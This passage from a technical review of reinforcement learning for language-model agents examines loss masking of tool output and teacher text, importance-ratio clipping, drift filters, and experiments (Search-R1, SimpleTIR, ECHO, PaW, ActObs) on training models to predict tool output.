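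Removing the clip probably changes nothing by itself in the paper's setting. The paper keeps only R1 solutions with correct answers, so their advantage is never negative, and the clip had no effect on positive advantages anyway. But in agent training, a teacher's step can be part of a run that later fails, and the clip then determines whether the loss penalizes the teacher's tokens.

Importance sampling calls for **the author's probability** as the denominator. A trainer can compute it for an open-weight teacher that uses the same tokens, but no such number exists for a human author.

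Clipping works poorly even with the teacher's exact probabilities. Suppose a teacher chooses between two words, writing the first 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, while the policy gives them probabilities of 0.001 and 0.999. The ratios of the policy's probability to the teacher's are 0.0011 and 9.99. Before clipping, these ratios average 1 when weighted by how often the teacher writes each word, and an advantage that is the same for both words has no net effect, as it should in a correct estimate.

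Clipping upsets the balance. If the shared advantage is +1, clipping removes the gradient from the common word, whose ratio is 9.99, and keeps the small push up on the rare word. If the advantage is −1, it removes the gradient from the rare word and keeps the push down on the common one. Both cases raise the rare word's logit by about 0.001 on average, when the change would be zero without clipping, so in this example the policy learns to imitate the teacher slightly whatever the sign of the advantage.

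Removing the clip restores the average but adds noise, because one occurrence in ten carries nearly all the weight. The correction for a whole passage is the product of its words' ratios, and in this example each additional word multiplies the mean square of that product by ten. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue against importance weighting on old solutions that the policy would hardly ever write, because it has high variance without clipping and is biased with it. Their method, PrefixRL, masks the opening taken from an old solution.

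The ratio also requires what Mao and colleagues call common support, which means the author must have some chance of writing every token the policy might write. A compiler fails this condition because it prints one message with probability 1. The stand-in value is therefore correct for compiler output, but the ratio still can't cancel the effect of a constant advantage, because the tokens that would balance the sum never occur. So no choice of denominator can replace a mask for tool output.

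### Softer weights for expert text

Some trainers want the model to learn from the expert's tokens, not just use them as context. If they use a denominator of 1, they face a problem that Yan and colleagues observed when they first mixed R1's solutions into GRPO. Training quickly raised the probability of expert tokens that the model already considered likely, but had little effect on the unlikely ones, from which the model might have learned something. The model's entropy, a measure of how spread out its next-token probabilities are, collapsed faster than in ordinary reinforcement learning.

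LUFFY's remedy is to pass the ratio through a shaping function. Writing $\pi$ for the policy's probability of the expert's token, which is also the ratio $\rho$ here:

$$f(\rho) = \frac{\rho}{\rho + \gamma}, \qquad \text{weight} = \pi f'(\pi) = \frac{\gamma\,\pi}{(\pi+\gamma)^2}, \qquad \gamma = 0.1$$

For very rare tokens, the weight is about $\pi/\gamma$, which is ten times what the plain ratio gives when $\gamma = 0.1$. The weight peaks at 0.25 for tokens with probability $\gamma$ and then declines. Yan and colleagues tried values of $\gamma$ from 0.05 to 0.5 and got the best accuracy at 0.1. Zhong and colleagues later raised $\gamma$ to 0.2 to stabilize LUFFY in a coding experiment, which roughly halves the weight of the rarest tokens.

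MOER itself uses a different weight, which it takes from an earlier method called TRAPO:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{off}} = \frac{\pi}{\max(\operatorname{sg}(\pi),\ \gamma)}\,\hat{A}, \qquad \text{weight} = \min\Big(1,\ \frac{\pi}{\gamma}\Big), \qquad \gamma = 0.1$$

Training maximizes this quantity, treating whatever is inside $\operatorname{sg}$ (stop-gradient) as a constant. The weight is the same as in SFT when the probability is above 0.1, and shrinks in proportion to the probability below that. MOER then multiplies the whole term by a coefficient $\alpha$, set to 0.2 for its main model.

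The table compares these weights at an advantage of 1. The last column shows how many updates, relative to SFT, it takes to raise the token's probability from 0.001 to 0.5 in a toy calculation where training adjusts only that token's logit.

| Loss on the expert's token | Weight at 0.001 | Weight at 0.5 | Updates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ratio with denominator 1 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 128 |
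| LUFFY | 0.0098 | 0.14 | 16 |
| MOER before $\alpha$ | 0.01 | 1 | 13 |
| MOER with $\alpha = 0.2$ | 0.002 | 0.2 | 65 |

LUFFY's shaping gives rare tokens more relative weight than the plain ratio does, and it is usually described as emphasizing them. But it still gives a token with probability 0.001 only a fourteenth of the weight of a token with probability 0.5, whereas SFT weights the two equally.

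Zhong and colleagues conclude that the various losses for expert text are all softened versions of SFT, and the algebra supports this. They all push along $\nabla\log\pi$ for the expert's token, the same direction as cross-entropy, and differ only in the size of the push. Their appendix lists the factor that multiplies $\nabla\pi$ in each loss. For SFT the factor is $1/\pi$, which grows without limit as a token gets rarer. For LUFFY it stays between about 0.08 and 10, for TRAPO between 1 and 10, and for CHORD, a related method, between 0 and 1. When Zhong and colleagues put other methods' losses into MOER, the average score in mathematics stayed within about two points of the original. Entropy during training did differ. LUFFY's loss produced high entropy, while a loss that keeps only the most uncertain fifth of the expert's tokens made entropy collapse.

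The name "importance sampling" is misleading when the denominator is 1, because the ratio then contains no information about who wrote the text. The ratio is just the probability the current policy assigns to the token, so less likely tokens get less weight. This weighting may be useful for reasons unrelated to correcting for who wrote the text.

The advantage separates these losses from SFT. LUFFY subtracts the mean reward of the group without dividing by the standard deviation, so the policy imitates the expert less on each problem as it learns to solve it. The expert's solution has an advantage of 0.875 if all seven of the policy's own attempts fail, 0.125 if six succeed, and zero if all seven succeed.

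This works because the expert's solution always scores 1. MOER gives the policy only the opening of an expert's solution and lets it write the rest, so the answer may be wrong. When it is, MOER discards the attempt and substitutes the expert's full solution, so no sequence containing expert text can have a negative advantage. A trainer who applied LUFFY's or MOER's weight to a teacher's step inside an ordinary agent run would lose that protection, and failed runs would make the policy less likely to produce the teacher's words.

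MOER also applies the softened weight to the text the policy wrote after the opening. The old policy's score is available for this text because the policy sampled it, but Zhong and colleagues treat it as off-policy for two reasons. The opening leads to places the policy would rarely reach alone, and discarding failures makes the surviving completions an unfair sample. The second reason is stronger. If a quarter of completions succeed, each successful completion is four times as common among the survivors as the old policy's score implies. The first reason depends on the goal, because the completions are on-policy for a policy that will always have the opening.

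### Why the policy's own tokens still need the clip

Yan and colleagues removed the clip from the policy's own tokens too. The main formula in their paper still includes it, but they drop it in an appendix because, they argue, guidance from R1 moves the policy so far that clipping becomes frequent and holds back learning.

Removing the clip is fairly safe for the expert's text but much less safe for the policy's. The expert's tokens have a denominator of 1, so their ratio cannot exceed 1. For a token that the old policy sampled at a probability of 0.001, the ratio can reach 1,000. If such a token has a positive advantage and its probability rises to 0.05 during reuse, its weight is 50, so the next update pushes it harder than the last. Clipping would have stopped the increase at a probability of 0.0012. A negative advantage is less dangerous because the weight falls along with the probability.

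Zhong and colleagues tested this by varying how often the trainer reuses each batch. LUFFY became unstable late in training with two updates per batch, and with four it collapsed midway and its entropy rose sharply. MOER, which restores the clip for the policy's own tokens, remained stable in both settings. The two methods differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the clip, but they also report that removing the clip from MOER made it unstable. The clip limits also needed tuning, since a symmetric range of 0.2 led to entropy collapse and raising the upper limit to 0.24 avoided it.

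### What else the mask has to reach

An inserted token whose loss is set to zero still enters several other quantities that a training step computes over the whole sequence. Inserted text can distort the update to the policy's own tokens through any of these quantities.

**Ratios for a whole response.** Some methods compute one ratio per response and use it to decide how to treat all its tokens. This ratio is usually the geometric mean of the token ratios, which is equivalent to averaging their logarithms. *CARM* shows that token ratios of 10 and 0.1 then average to 1, although neither is close to 1. It proposes averaging the absolute values of the logarithms instead, and dropping responses when the exponential of this average is above a threshold such as 1.02.

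Including inserted tokens distorts either average. With a denominator of 1, the rare teacher word contributes a logarithm of −6.9. At CARM's threshold of 1.02, that one word disqualifies any response shorter than about 349 tokens, even if the probabilities of the policy's own words have not changed. The policy then learns nothing from that response, even if the rest of it was good.

When the denominator is the old policy's score, inserted tokens can cause the opposite error. Their log ratios start at 0, and if their probabilities don't change, they dilute the average. If the policy's own 100 tokens have drifted by an average of 3%, the response would fail the clipping test on those tokens alone, but pass with 100 unchanged tokens of tool output included. Kakkar and colleagues avoid both errors by computing both the ratio and the loss only where the mask is 1.

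Mao and colleagues' own method, CPPO, raises a similar issue. It measures how far the current policy's next-token distribution has moved from the old one, keeps a running average of this divergence along the response, and tightens the limit on later tokens once the average gets high. It also sets stricter limits for early positions than for late ones. They designed and tested it on single responses written entirely by the policy. In an agent run, changed predictions about a long tool output could raise the average and tighten the limit on the command that follows. The tool output would also move that command to a later position, where the limit is looser. Both the average and the position count would need to skip inserted tokens.

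The policy loss is a sum over tokens divided by a token count, and papers differ on which tokens they count. *CARM* describes an average over the tokens of the responses it keeps. Prignano and colleagues divide by all response tokens, including those the DPPO mask removes. For the `pytest` run, dividing by all 150 tokens instead of the 30 that the policy sampled would cut the policy gradient to a fifth.

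This factor matters because it varies with the length of the tool output; common optimisers such as Adam would largely cancel a constant one. If the trainer averages within each run, a command counts for less in a run with a long log file than in a run with a short one. If the trainer averages over the batch, the effective step size depends on how much text the tools returned in that batch.

LUFFY averages the loss over the expert's and the policy's tokens together. If R1's solution has 8,000 tokens and the policy's seven attempts have 1,000 each, the total rises from 7,000 to 15,000, and the weight of each of the policy's tokens falls by more than half. Most of that reduction comes from expert tokens that may have almost no gradient.

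Many objectives penalize drift from a reference model using the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Others, including those of LUFFY and MOER, add a small bonus for entropy. If the mask covers only the policy-gradient term, these terms still train the model at the inserted positions. The KL penalty pulls the model's predictions of tool output back toward those of the reference model, and the entropy bonus makes it less certain about what the tool will print. Kakkar and colleagues apply their tool mask to a loss that includes the KL penalty.

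Leaving inserted text unmasked also distorts measurements of policy drift. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, monitor drift without penalising it, using the average of $r - \log r - 1$, where $r$ is the token's importance ratio. This average estimates a KL divergence only if the old policy sampled the tokens. An inserted token whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.002 adds 0.31 to the sum being averaged, while a token that rises from 0.50 to 0.55 adds 0.005. A few inserted tokens could therefore make a stable training run look as if it were diverging.

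PPO in its original form uses a critic, a second model that predicts the final reward from each point in the text. GRPO has no critic, but Prignano and colleagues add one for their last round of reinforcement learning. They train it on every response token to predict the run's final reward.

Training the critic at inserted positions is mostly harmless and may help, because the critic estimates expected return rather than predicting the next token, and an error message is good evidence about that return. Compared with a group average, a baseline that depends on the current state would also shrink the unwanted prediction term on unmasked observations, but not the covariance term.

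Credit can shrink too much as it passes across the masked span. Generalized advantage estimation, the usual method with a critic, adds up the changes in predicted reward after a token, multiplying each change by $\lambda$ for every token in between. With $\lambda = 0.95$, an improvement that appears at the end of a 60-token tool output contributes under 5% of its size to the preceding command's advantage. The calculation should therefore treat the whole tool output as one step or set $\lambda$ to 1.

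Another way to mask a token is to set its advantage to zero. The effect on the policy-gradient term is the same, but KL and entropy terms do not contain the advantage, so they still apply to the token. Baherwani and colleagues use this method on filler tokens, which are meaningless sequences, such as lists of fruit, that the model writes before an answer. They also leave these tokens out of the token count.

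Their result also suggests that such a mask may not stop training from changing how the model produces the masked tokens. In the multiplication runs, the model settled on three kinds of filler after around 30 updates, although no filler token had ever been a target. Unlike inserted text, this filler was generated by the policy itself, but the loss on the answers still affected it through the shared parameters.

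### Filters that mask inserted text by accident

The policy's own tokens can have extreme ratios too, when a batch is old or when the generating and training software compute different probabilities for the same token. Many training systems therefore drop tokens with extreme ratios. Baherwani and colleagues use clipping and also remove the gradient of any token whose ratio is outside the range 0.5 to 2. This catches tokens that clipping lets through, such as one with a negative advantage and a ratio of 10.

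If the trainer deliberately leaves a teacher's step unmasked, with a denominator of 1, the filter removes every token to which the policy gives a probability below 0.5. The remaining tokens are ones the policy would probably have written anyway, such as the end of a long word, a closing bracket, or the second half of a familiar file path. The model therefore learns almost nothing from the teacher, although the trainer believes it is learning. A softened weight such as LUFFY's doesn't help if the filter runs first.

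The same filter can hide a missing mask on tool output. A placeholder log-probability of 0 gives surprising tokens tiny ratios, so the filter drops them and training looks healthy. If someone later replaces the placeholder with the old policy's log-probability, perhaps to fix an unrelated bug, all the ratios become 1. The filter then stops dropping the tool output, and the full policy-gradient loss immediately applies to it.

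Filters that act on whole responses can also change which runs the policy trains on. *CARM* describes a rule in DeepSeek-V3.2, a large open-weight model, that drops responses for excessive drift only when their advantage is negative. If such a rule included teacher text scored against 1, it could discard failed runs that contained a teacher's step and keep the successful ones. Training would then be close to filtered imitation, even though no setting specified it.

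Tests based on divergence, as in DPPO's original form and CPPO, do not have this side effect. They compare the old and current policies' predictions at a position, and the result does not depend on who wrote the token there. For the same reason, they do not protect against a missing mask. A simple way to check both kinds of filter is to record who wrote each token and log the share of tokens each filter drops, separately for the policy, the tools and any teacher.

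## Experiments on tool output as a training target

According to policy-gradient theory, tool output should be excluded from the policy-gradient loss but can be trained on with a cross-entropy loss. Researchers have tried training on tool output with both losses since March 2025. Unmasking search results in the policy-gradient loss clearly hurt a search agent. Adding a cross-entropy loss on tool output has helped more often than not, but the size of the gain depends on the weight of that loss, the kind of output and the model's earlier training.

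### Search results in the policy-gradient loss

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer factual questions with a search engine. When the model writes a query between two search tags, software inserts the three best-matching passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and the model continues from there. A run earns a reward of 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. They used two base models from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 family, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters (3B and 7B). They trained each for 500 steps of PPO, once with a loss mask on the passages and once without. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

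| Test set | 7B, masked | 7B, unmasked | 3B, masked | 3B, unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 48.0 | 38.8 | 40.6 | 34.6 |
| TriviaQA | 63.8 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 48.4 |
| PopQA | 45.7 | 39.1 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| HotpotQA | 43.3 | 32.5 | 28.4 | 24.1 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 38.2 | 32.1 | 27.3 | 24.4 |
| Musique | 19.6 | 10.8 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Bamboogle | 43.2 | 30.4 | 8.8 | 10.4 |
| Average | 43.1 | 34.3 | 30.3 | 26.2 |

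The masked 7B model outscored the unmasked one on all seven test sets, and the masked 3B model did so on five. On the other two, both 3B models scored very low, and the unmasked model's lead on Bamboogle was two questions out of 125. Jin and colleagues also report that the models improved more, and more stably, with the mask. Instruction-tuned versions of the same models that received retrieved passages once and had no further training scored 30.4 (7B) and 27.0 (3B), so the 3B model trained without the mask ended slightly below its baseline.

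Each setting has one score, with no estimate of how much a rerun would vary. Other changes to the recipe also lowered the 7B average, by 8.1 points when GRPO replaced PPO and by 3.1 when five passages were retrieved instead of three. Still, the average fell without masking at both model sizes, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The cause is less certain, because removing the mask both trains the model on the retrieved passages and adds their tokens to the count that divides the loss. Passages can take up to 500 tokens per search, so they can easily outnumber the tokens the policy wrote. Some of the damage may therefore come from a weaker training signal on the queries and answers.

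Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *R-Search*, used the same mask for a later search agent. They argue that retrieved text would add noise to the gradient, but they did not test training on it. Their agent also collects evidence from the retrieved passages before answering, and is prompted to keep the original wording. They leave this evidence unmasked because the policy sampled it. Removing the evidence step lowered scores on all seven test sets, but it also removed the rewards for good evidence, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the mask.

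### Masked output can still upset later turns

Masking excludes tool output from the loss, but the policy still has to continue from that output. In *SimpleTIR*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B base model to solve mathematics problems over several turns by writing Python code and reading the results. They masked the interpreter's output throughout, yet gradient size jumped suddenly during training and the model's performance collapsed. A version in which the model wrote only one response, and so never read any output, trained smoothly.

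They examined one failing run token by token. The model gave extremely low probabilities to some tokens in the interpreter's output. Its own text was confident in the first turn, had improbable stretches in the next two, and was nonsense by the fourth. They conclude that unfamiliar output makes the model's next turn more erratic, and that this erratic text becomes context for the following turn.

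To explain the jumps in gradient size, they derive the size of the gradient at one token, with respect to the model's logits $z_t$:

$$\|\nabla_{z_t}\mathcal{J}\|_2 = \frac{m_t}{\sum_j m_j}\;\rho_t\; g_t\;|\hat{A}|\;\sqrt{1 - 2P(c) + \sum_j P(j)^2}$$

Here $c$ is the sampled token, $P$ is the model's distribution at that position, and $g_t$ is 0 if clipping removes the gradient and 1 otherwise. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01. The square root is about 0.014 if the model samples the likely token and about 1.40 if it samples the unlikely one, which is about a hundred times as large.

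The square root never exceeds 1.41, so it can keep gradients large but cannot make them explode. The importance ratio $\rho_t$ can, because clipping does not limit how far it rises in a failed run, and it changes fastest for rare tokens.

Dropping every run that contained a "void turn", a turn with neither a complete code block nor a final answer, stabilised training. Dropping tokens with extreme ratios or runs with very improbable text did not have this effect. With the void-turn filter, the 7B model scored 50.5% on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 22.1% for a model trained without tools. A model trained over several turns without the filter did worse than the one trained without tools.

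The filter's success does not show that unfamiliar output caused the instability, because the stable single-turn version also had shorter runs and gave the model's mistakes no chance to accumulate. A better test would replace the interpreter's output with text of similar length and content in a more familiar style.

If unfamiliar output is the cause, training the model to predict tool output might make later turns more stable. Shrivastava and colleagues say void-turn filtering is compatible with their prediction loss, but their experiments tested whether predicting tool output makes a better agent.

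### Predicting terminal output during reinforcement learning

Their method, ECHO, keeps the usual GRPO loss on the agent's actions and adds a weighted cross-entropy loss on terminal output:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ECHO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Env}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{Env}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{O}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{O}'} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

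$\mathcal{O}$ is the set of all observation tokens, and $\mathcal{O}'$ is the subset that the model learns to predict. The model already computes predictions for these tokens when it processes the run, so ECHO needs no extra runs or second pass. ECHO also lets the model learn from failed runs, which matters because often fewer than 15% of the 8B model's runs succeeded.

ECHO excludes from $\mathcal{O}'$ the warnings that the agent software adds when it cannot parse a command. The model memorised these warnings within about 60 training steps, as their cross-entropy fell from about 5.6 to below 0.05. Real terminal output stayed at a cross-entropy of 0.05 to 0.10 and continued to provide a gradient.

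Shrivastava and colleagues tried seven values of $\lambda$:

| Weight $\lambda$ | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.001, 0.005 | Too weak to improve prediction reliably |
| 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 | Useful range |
| 0.1 | Task performance stalled or fell |
| 0.2 | Some runs collapsed into useless behaviour with easily predicted output |

The collapse at 0.2 is surprising because the loss does not directly reward predictable commands. The gradient is computed with the recorded run held fixed, so it only raises the probability of the output that followed each command. The shift in behaviour must come indirectly, through the parameters that prediction and action share.

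The main comparison covers three models, each trained for 500 steps with GRPO and with ECHO. The table shows pass@1, the percentage of single attempts that succeed, on three sets of terminal tasks: a held-out sample of the training tasks; TBLite, a set suited to small models; and TerminalBench-2.0, a harder public benchmark.

| Starting model | Training | Held-out tasks | TBLite | TerminalBench-2.0 |
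|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 54.9 | 9.5 | 2.70 |
| | ECHO | 63.7 | 11.4 | 5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B after SFT on expert runs | GRPO | 63.5 | 11.6 | 7.64 |
| | ECHO | 73.1 | 12.9 | 7.87 |
| Qwen3-14B | GRPO | 60.3 | 9.8 | 5.17 |
| | ECHO | 65.0 | 15.1 | 10.79 |

ECHO has the higher score in every pair, but the benchmark scores are based on few successes. Each model attempted each of the 89 tasks in TerminalBench-2.0 five times, for a total of 445 attempts. The 8B model's rise from 2.70% to 5.17% is an increase from 12 successes to 23. The model that had already learned from expert runs went from 34 to 35. Shrivastava and colleagues put the standard error of each score at about 1.5 points, so the 8B gain is only a little larger than the uncertainty in the difference. The 14B gain, from 23 successes to 48, is much harder to attribute to chance.

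ECHO also made the models better at predicting terminal output. The 8B model was tested on output from runs by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. On held-out tasks, its cross-entropy fell from 0.29 to 0.07, meaning the probability it typically assigned to the correct token rose from about 0.75 to 0.93. On less familiar development tasks, cross-entropy fell less, from 0.46 to 0.32.

ECHO can provide some of the benefit of expert demonstrations. On the held-out tasks, the 8B model trained with ECHO matched the one trained on about 15,000 expert runs and then with GRPO. On TerminalBench-2.0, it closed half the gap to that model. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that a model learns both how terminals behave and how to plan a task from expert runs, but learns only how terminals behave from predicting their output.

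The most direct evidence that prediction changes actions comes from an experiment with no reward. It started from the best 8B ECHO model, switched off the GRPO loss and trained for up to 100 more steps on terminal output alone. The success rate rose by 10.0 percentage points on PyTerm, a set of Python tasks where the model started at about 11%. It rose by 5.2 points on the development tasks and 3.8 on the held-out tasks, but fell by 3.9 on TBLite. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they are the best changes found during each run.

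For every set except the held-out tasks, they also kept only runs in which all tool calls were valid. Without this filter, the model could be trained to predict the results of its own malformed commands. They suspect performance on TBLite fell because its terminal output is less closely tied to the choices that solve the task. In Python tasks, by contrast, an error message often points directly at the line to change.

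### Predicting noisy output

Some tool output is impossible to predict, such as the random product codes in a shopping site's search results, and cross-entropy produces the largest gradients on those tokens. Lu, Lin and colleagues designed PaW for such cases and described it in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026). They tested it on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and on questions that require web-style search.

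PaW first chooses which outputs to learn from. It ranks the steps of a run by how uncertain the model was about its action, measured as the average of $-\log \pi_\theta$ over the action's tokens, and keeps the most uncertain 75%. PaW assumes that the model learns little from the result of a routine action.

It then replaces the cross-entropy $-\log p$ with $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the actual token, and drops tokens with $p$ above 0.2. The table shows how strongly each loss raises the logit of the actual token.

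| Probability $p$ | Cross-entropy: $1-p$ | PaW before the cut-off: $p(1-p)$ | PaW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0 |

An importance ratio with a denominator of 1 also weights a teacher's tokens by $p$, which is a drawback when the rare tokens are worth learning. Most rare tokens in a shopping site's output aren't worth learning. Lu and colleagues examined 1,000 of the least probable WebShop tokens and found that 81% were surface noise, mainly product codes, and 0.2% carried information needed for the task.

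Finally, PaW sets the weight of the prediction loss separately for each group of runs:

$$\lambda_g = \Big[\,1 - \frac{\bar{R}_g}{R_{\max}}\Big]_+$$

$\bar{R}_g$ is the group's average return and $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible return. A group that always fails gets a weight of 1, and one that always succeeds gets 0.

Adding PaW to GRPO raised a 1.5B model's success rate from 70.0% to 77.9% on ALFWorld and from 60.6% to 68.6% on WebShop. These are averages over three training runs, which differed by roughly three to five points. Each gain is moderately convincing on its own, and more so because PaW also helped with other model sizes and reinforcement-learning algorithms. The largest gain was for a 3B Llama model on WebShop, where GRPO had almost nothing to learn from. The model reached 4.0% with GRPO alone and 62.2% with PaW, apparently because prediction training helped it achieve its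 first successes.

When Lu and colleagues replaced their own loss with plain cross-entropy, the scores were 68.5% and 57.2%, slightly below GRPO alone. They attribute this to overfitting to noise. The loss weight may be just as important a cause, since PaW's weight is about 0.4 at a success rate of 60%, and ECHO had already begun to fail at 0.1. The two methods average their losses differently, so the weights are not strictly comparable, but testing cross-entropy at a weight near 0.05 would have been useful.

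Two controls tested whether any additional prediction task would give the same benefit. Training on random tokens as targets gave 69.8% and 60.8%, about the same as GRPO alone. Training on real outputs paired with the wrong actions gave 72.2% and 61.2%. Most of the benefit therefore depends on learning which output follows which action.

Another test asked the models which of eight possible outputs an action would produce. On unfamiliar ALFWorld cases, the untrained model chose correctly 28% of the time, the GRPO model 22% and the PaW model 42%. GRPO on actions alone therefore made prediction worse in this test, whereas Shrivastava and colleagues found almost no change in prediction for terminals.

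### Changing the mask before reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues moved the prediction loss to an earlier stage, SFT. They used the 50,000 terminal sessions described earlier, which another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, had generated. One version trained on the actions alone, while the other, ActObs, trained on actions and terminal output with equal weight. Only the loss mask differed between them, not the data or the number of updates. Both versions then went through 135 steps of GRPO with no prediction loss.

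The table also includes a sequential control, a model trained on output alone for one pass through the data and then on actions alone for another. Each model attempted each of the 89 TerminalBench-2.0 tasks 16 times. Pass@16 is the percentage of tasks a model solved at least once.

| Training | 4B pass@1 | 4B pass@16 | 8B pass@1 | 8B pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, actions only | 4.5 | 16.9 | 9.2 | 24.7 |
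| SFT, ActObs | 4.4 | 18.0 | 7.9 | 22.5 |
| SFT, sequential | 4.4 | 18.0 | 8.3 | 24.7 |
| Actions only, then GRPO | 5.6 | 18.0 | 12.3 | 23.6 |
| ActObs, then GRPO | 7.2 | 19.1 | 11.0 | 27.0 |
| Sequential, then GRPO | 5.3 | 16.9 | 11.9 | 23.6 |
| Actions only, then ECHO | 5.9 | 18.0 | 9.6 | 25.8 |
| ActObs, then ECHO | 5.9 | 20.2 | 11.4 | 24.7 |

Before reinforcement learning, the 4B versions were almost equal and the 8B ActObs model was slightly behind. After GRPO, the 4B ActObs model led on both pass@1 and pass@16. The 8B ActObs model had a lower pass@1 (11.0% against 12.3%) but a higher pass@16 (27.0% against 23.6%).

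At pass@16, ActObs solved 24 tasks and the action-only model solved 21. Of the seven tasks that only one of them solved, ActObs solved five. Seven coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 45% of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence. The drop in pass@1 at 8B is slightly under two standard errors.

The clearest gain was on a different benchmark, aider-polyglot, which tests code editing in six programming languages. The 4B ActObs model scored slightly lower than the action-only model before GRPO, but afterward it reached 13.9%, compared with 9.7% for the action-only model. At 8B, the ActObs model led by 1.5 points. The published standard errors cover only repeated attempts by the same trained model, so they do not measure how much a new training run would change any of these results.

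ECHO performed worse here than in its original experiments. Starting from the 8B action-only model, it scored 9.6% on pass@1 compared with GRPO's 12.3%, a gap of nearly four standard errors, although it raised pass@16 and improved code editing. The starting model may explain much of this, since Shrivastava and colleagues also found almost no benchmark gain when they started from a model with expert SFT. Their appendix lists a weight of 0.02 for that case, although their main text gives 0.05 for all runs. Zhang and colleagues used 0.05.

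### What the ActObs controls establish

The sequential control had as much training in predicting output as ActObs, but after GRPO it did no better than the action-only model on TerminalBench-2.0. Another control was trained on both action and output tokens for the first 100 of 781 steps and on actions alone for the rest. After GRPO, its pass@8 at 8B was 19.1%, compared with 23.6% for ActObs and 21.0% for the action-only model. Later training on actions alone probably undoes what the model learned about output.

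Training in the opposite order, first on actions and then on tool output alone, was far worse. The resulting model solved no tasks, so training to predict output cannot replace training on actions.

Two more controls changed the tool output. When Zhang and colleagues paired actions with output from other sessions, pass@1 after SFT fell to 3.7%, compared with 7.9% for ActObs. When they used unrelated server logs instead, pass@1 stayed at 7.9%. Plausible but wrong output seems to do more harm than obviously unrelated output.

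This is weaker evidence than the shuffled runs in PaW, for two reasons. First, target text normally also stays in the context, so the swapped output probably taught the model to ignore what the terminal returned. After an error, that model repeated the same command 76% of the time, compared with 52% for ActObs. Second, there are no reported GRPO results for either control. The advantage of ActObs appeared only after GRPO, so training on the server logs might have produced some of it too.

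Varying the weight of the output loss gave a more gradual picture. The table shows the 8B results after GRPO.

| Weight on output during SFT | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.3 | 21.0 |
| 0.05 | 11.4 | 21.3 |
| 0.25 | 11.0 | 22.5 |
| 1 | 11.0 | 23.6 |

Training more on tool output steadily raised the chance that at least one of eight attempts would succeed, but slightly lowered the chance that a single attempt would. This trade-off is useful when a checker can pick out the successful attempt, and less so when the agent gets only one try.

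### Gradients and entropy in ActObs

To find out why such similar models diverged under GRPO, Zhang and colleagues measured the gradients from the action tokens and the output tokens separately during SFT. At the start, the two gradients pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.83 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Within 10 to 20 steps, the similarity fell to about zero and stayed there.

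From then on, training on actions taught the model almost nothing about output. By the end of action-only SFT, the output gradient was about 41 times as large as the action gradient, so the model still had much to learn about output. Under ActObs, it was about half as large.

Because the gradients are perpendicular, a small step that improves one kind of prediction hardly affects the other. This helps explain why the two versions scored alike after SFT, but not why GRPO would then benefit from better prediction of tool output.

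Zhang and colleagues point to the models' entropy after GRPO, which was 0.779 for the 8B ActObs model on its own runs, compared with 0.716 for the action-only model. ActObs had also moved less far from its starting point. The two models had similar entropy at the start of a command, but ActObs had higher entropy on later parts, such as options and file paths. In one task that only ActObs solved, it tried to start a virtual machine with 128, 512 and then 1,024 megabytes of memory until one setting worked.

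More randomness alone does not produce the gain. Raising the sampling temperature flattens a model's probabilities, but the action-only model solved no additional tasks when its temperature was raised until its entropy matched that of the model that showed the gain. The models trained with ECHO had even higher entropy but did not reach the same pass@16 at 8B. The gain seems to depend on which alternatives the model keeps open, but the experiments do not show how predicting output leads to better ones.

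### Why Search-R1 and the later studies can both be right

The studies that found harm mostly tested different losses from those that found benefits. The table includes the earlier experiment in *FireAct* on SFT with search results.

| Output | Loss on the output | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages (Jin and colleagues) | Policy gradient, full weight | Average 4.1 to 8.8 points lower |
| Search results (*FireAct*) | Cross-entropy in SFT, full weight | No consistent effect |
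| Wikipedia passages (Lu and colleagues) | PaW's softened loss | Average 0.9 to 3.0 points higher |
| Shop and household text (Lu and colleagues) | Cross-entropy, weight up to 1 | 1.5 to 3.4 points lower |
| Terminal output (Shrivastava and colleagues) | Cross-entropy, weight 0.02 to 0.05 | Higher, by very different amounts |
| Terminal output (Zhang and colleagues) | Cross-entropy in SFT, full weight | Mixed after GRPO |

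The closest comparison is between the two reinforcement learning experiments with Wikipedia passages, which both used Qwen2.5 models and the same seven test sets. Unmasking the passages hurt performance with the policy-gradient loss but gave a small gain with PaW's prediction loss. The experiments also used different algorithms and started from different Qwen2.5 models, so this is not a controlled test, but the results agree with the theory.

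The theory also suggests a cause for the problem in Search-R1. Passages that contain the answer tend to appear in successful runs, so the policy-gradient loss keeps raising their probability, as in the example of the tool that returns "ok". PPO's critic does not remove this effect.

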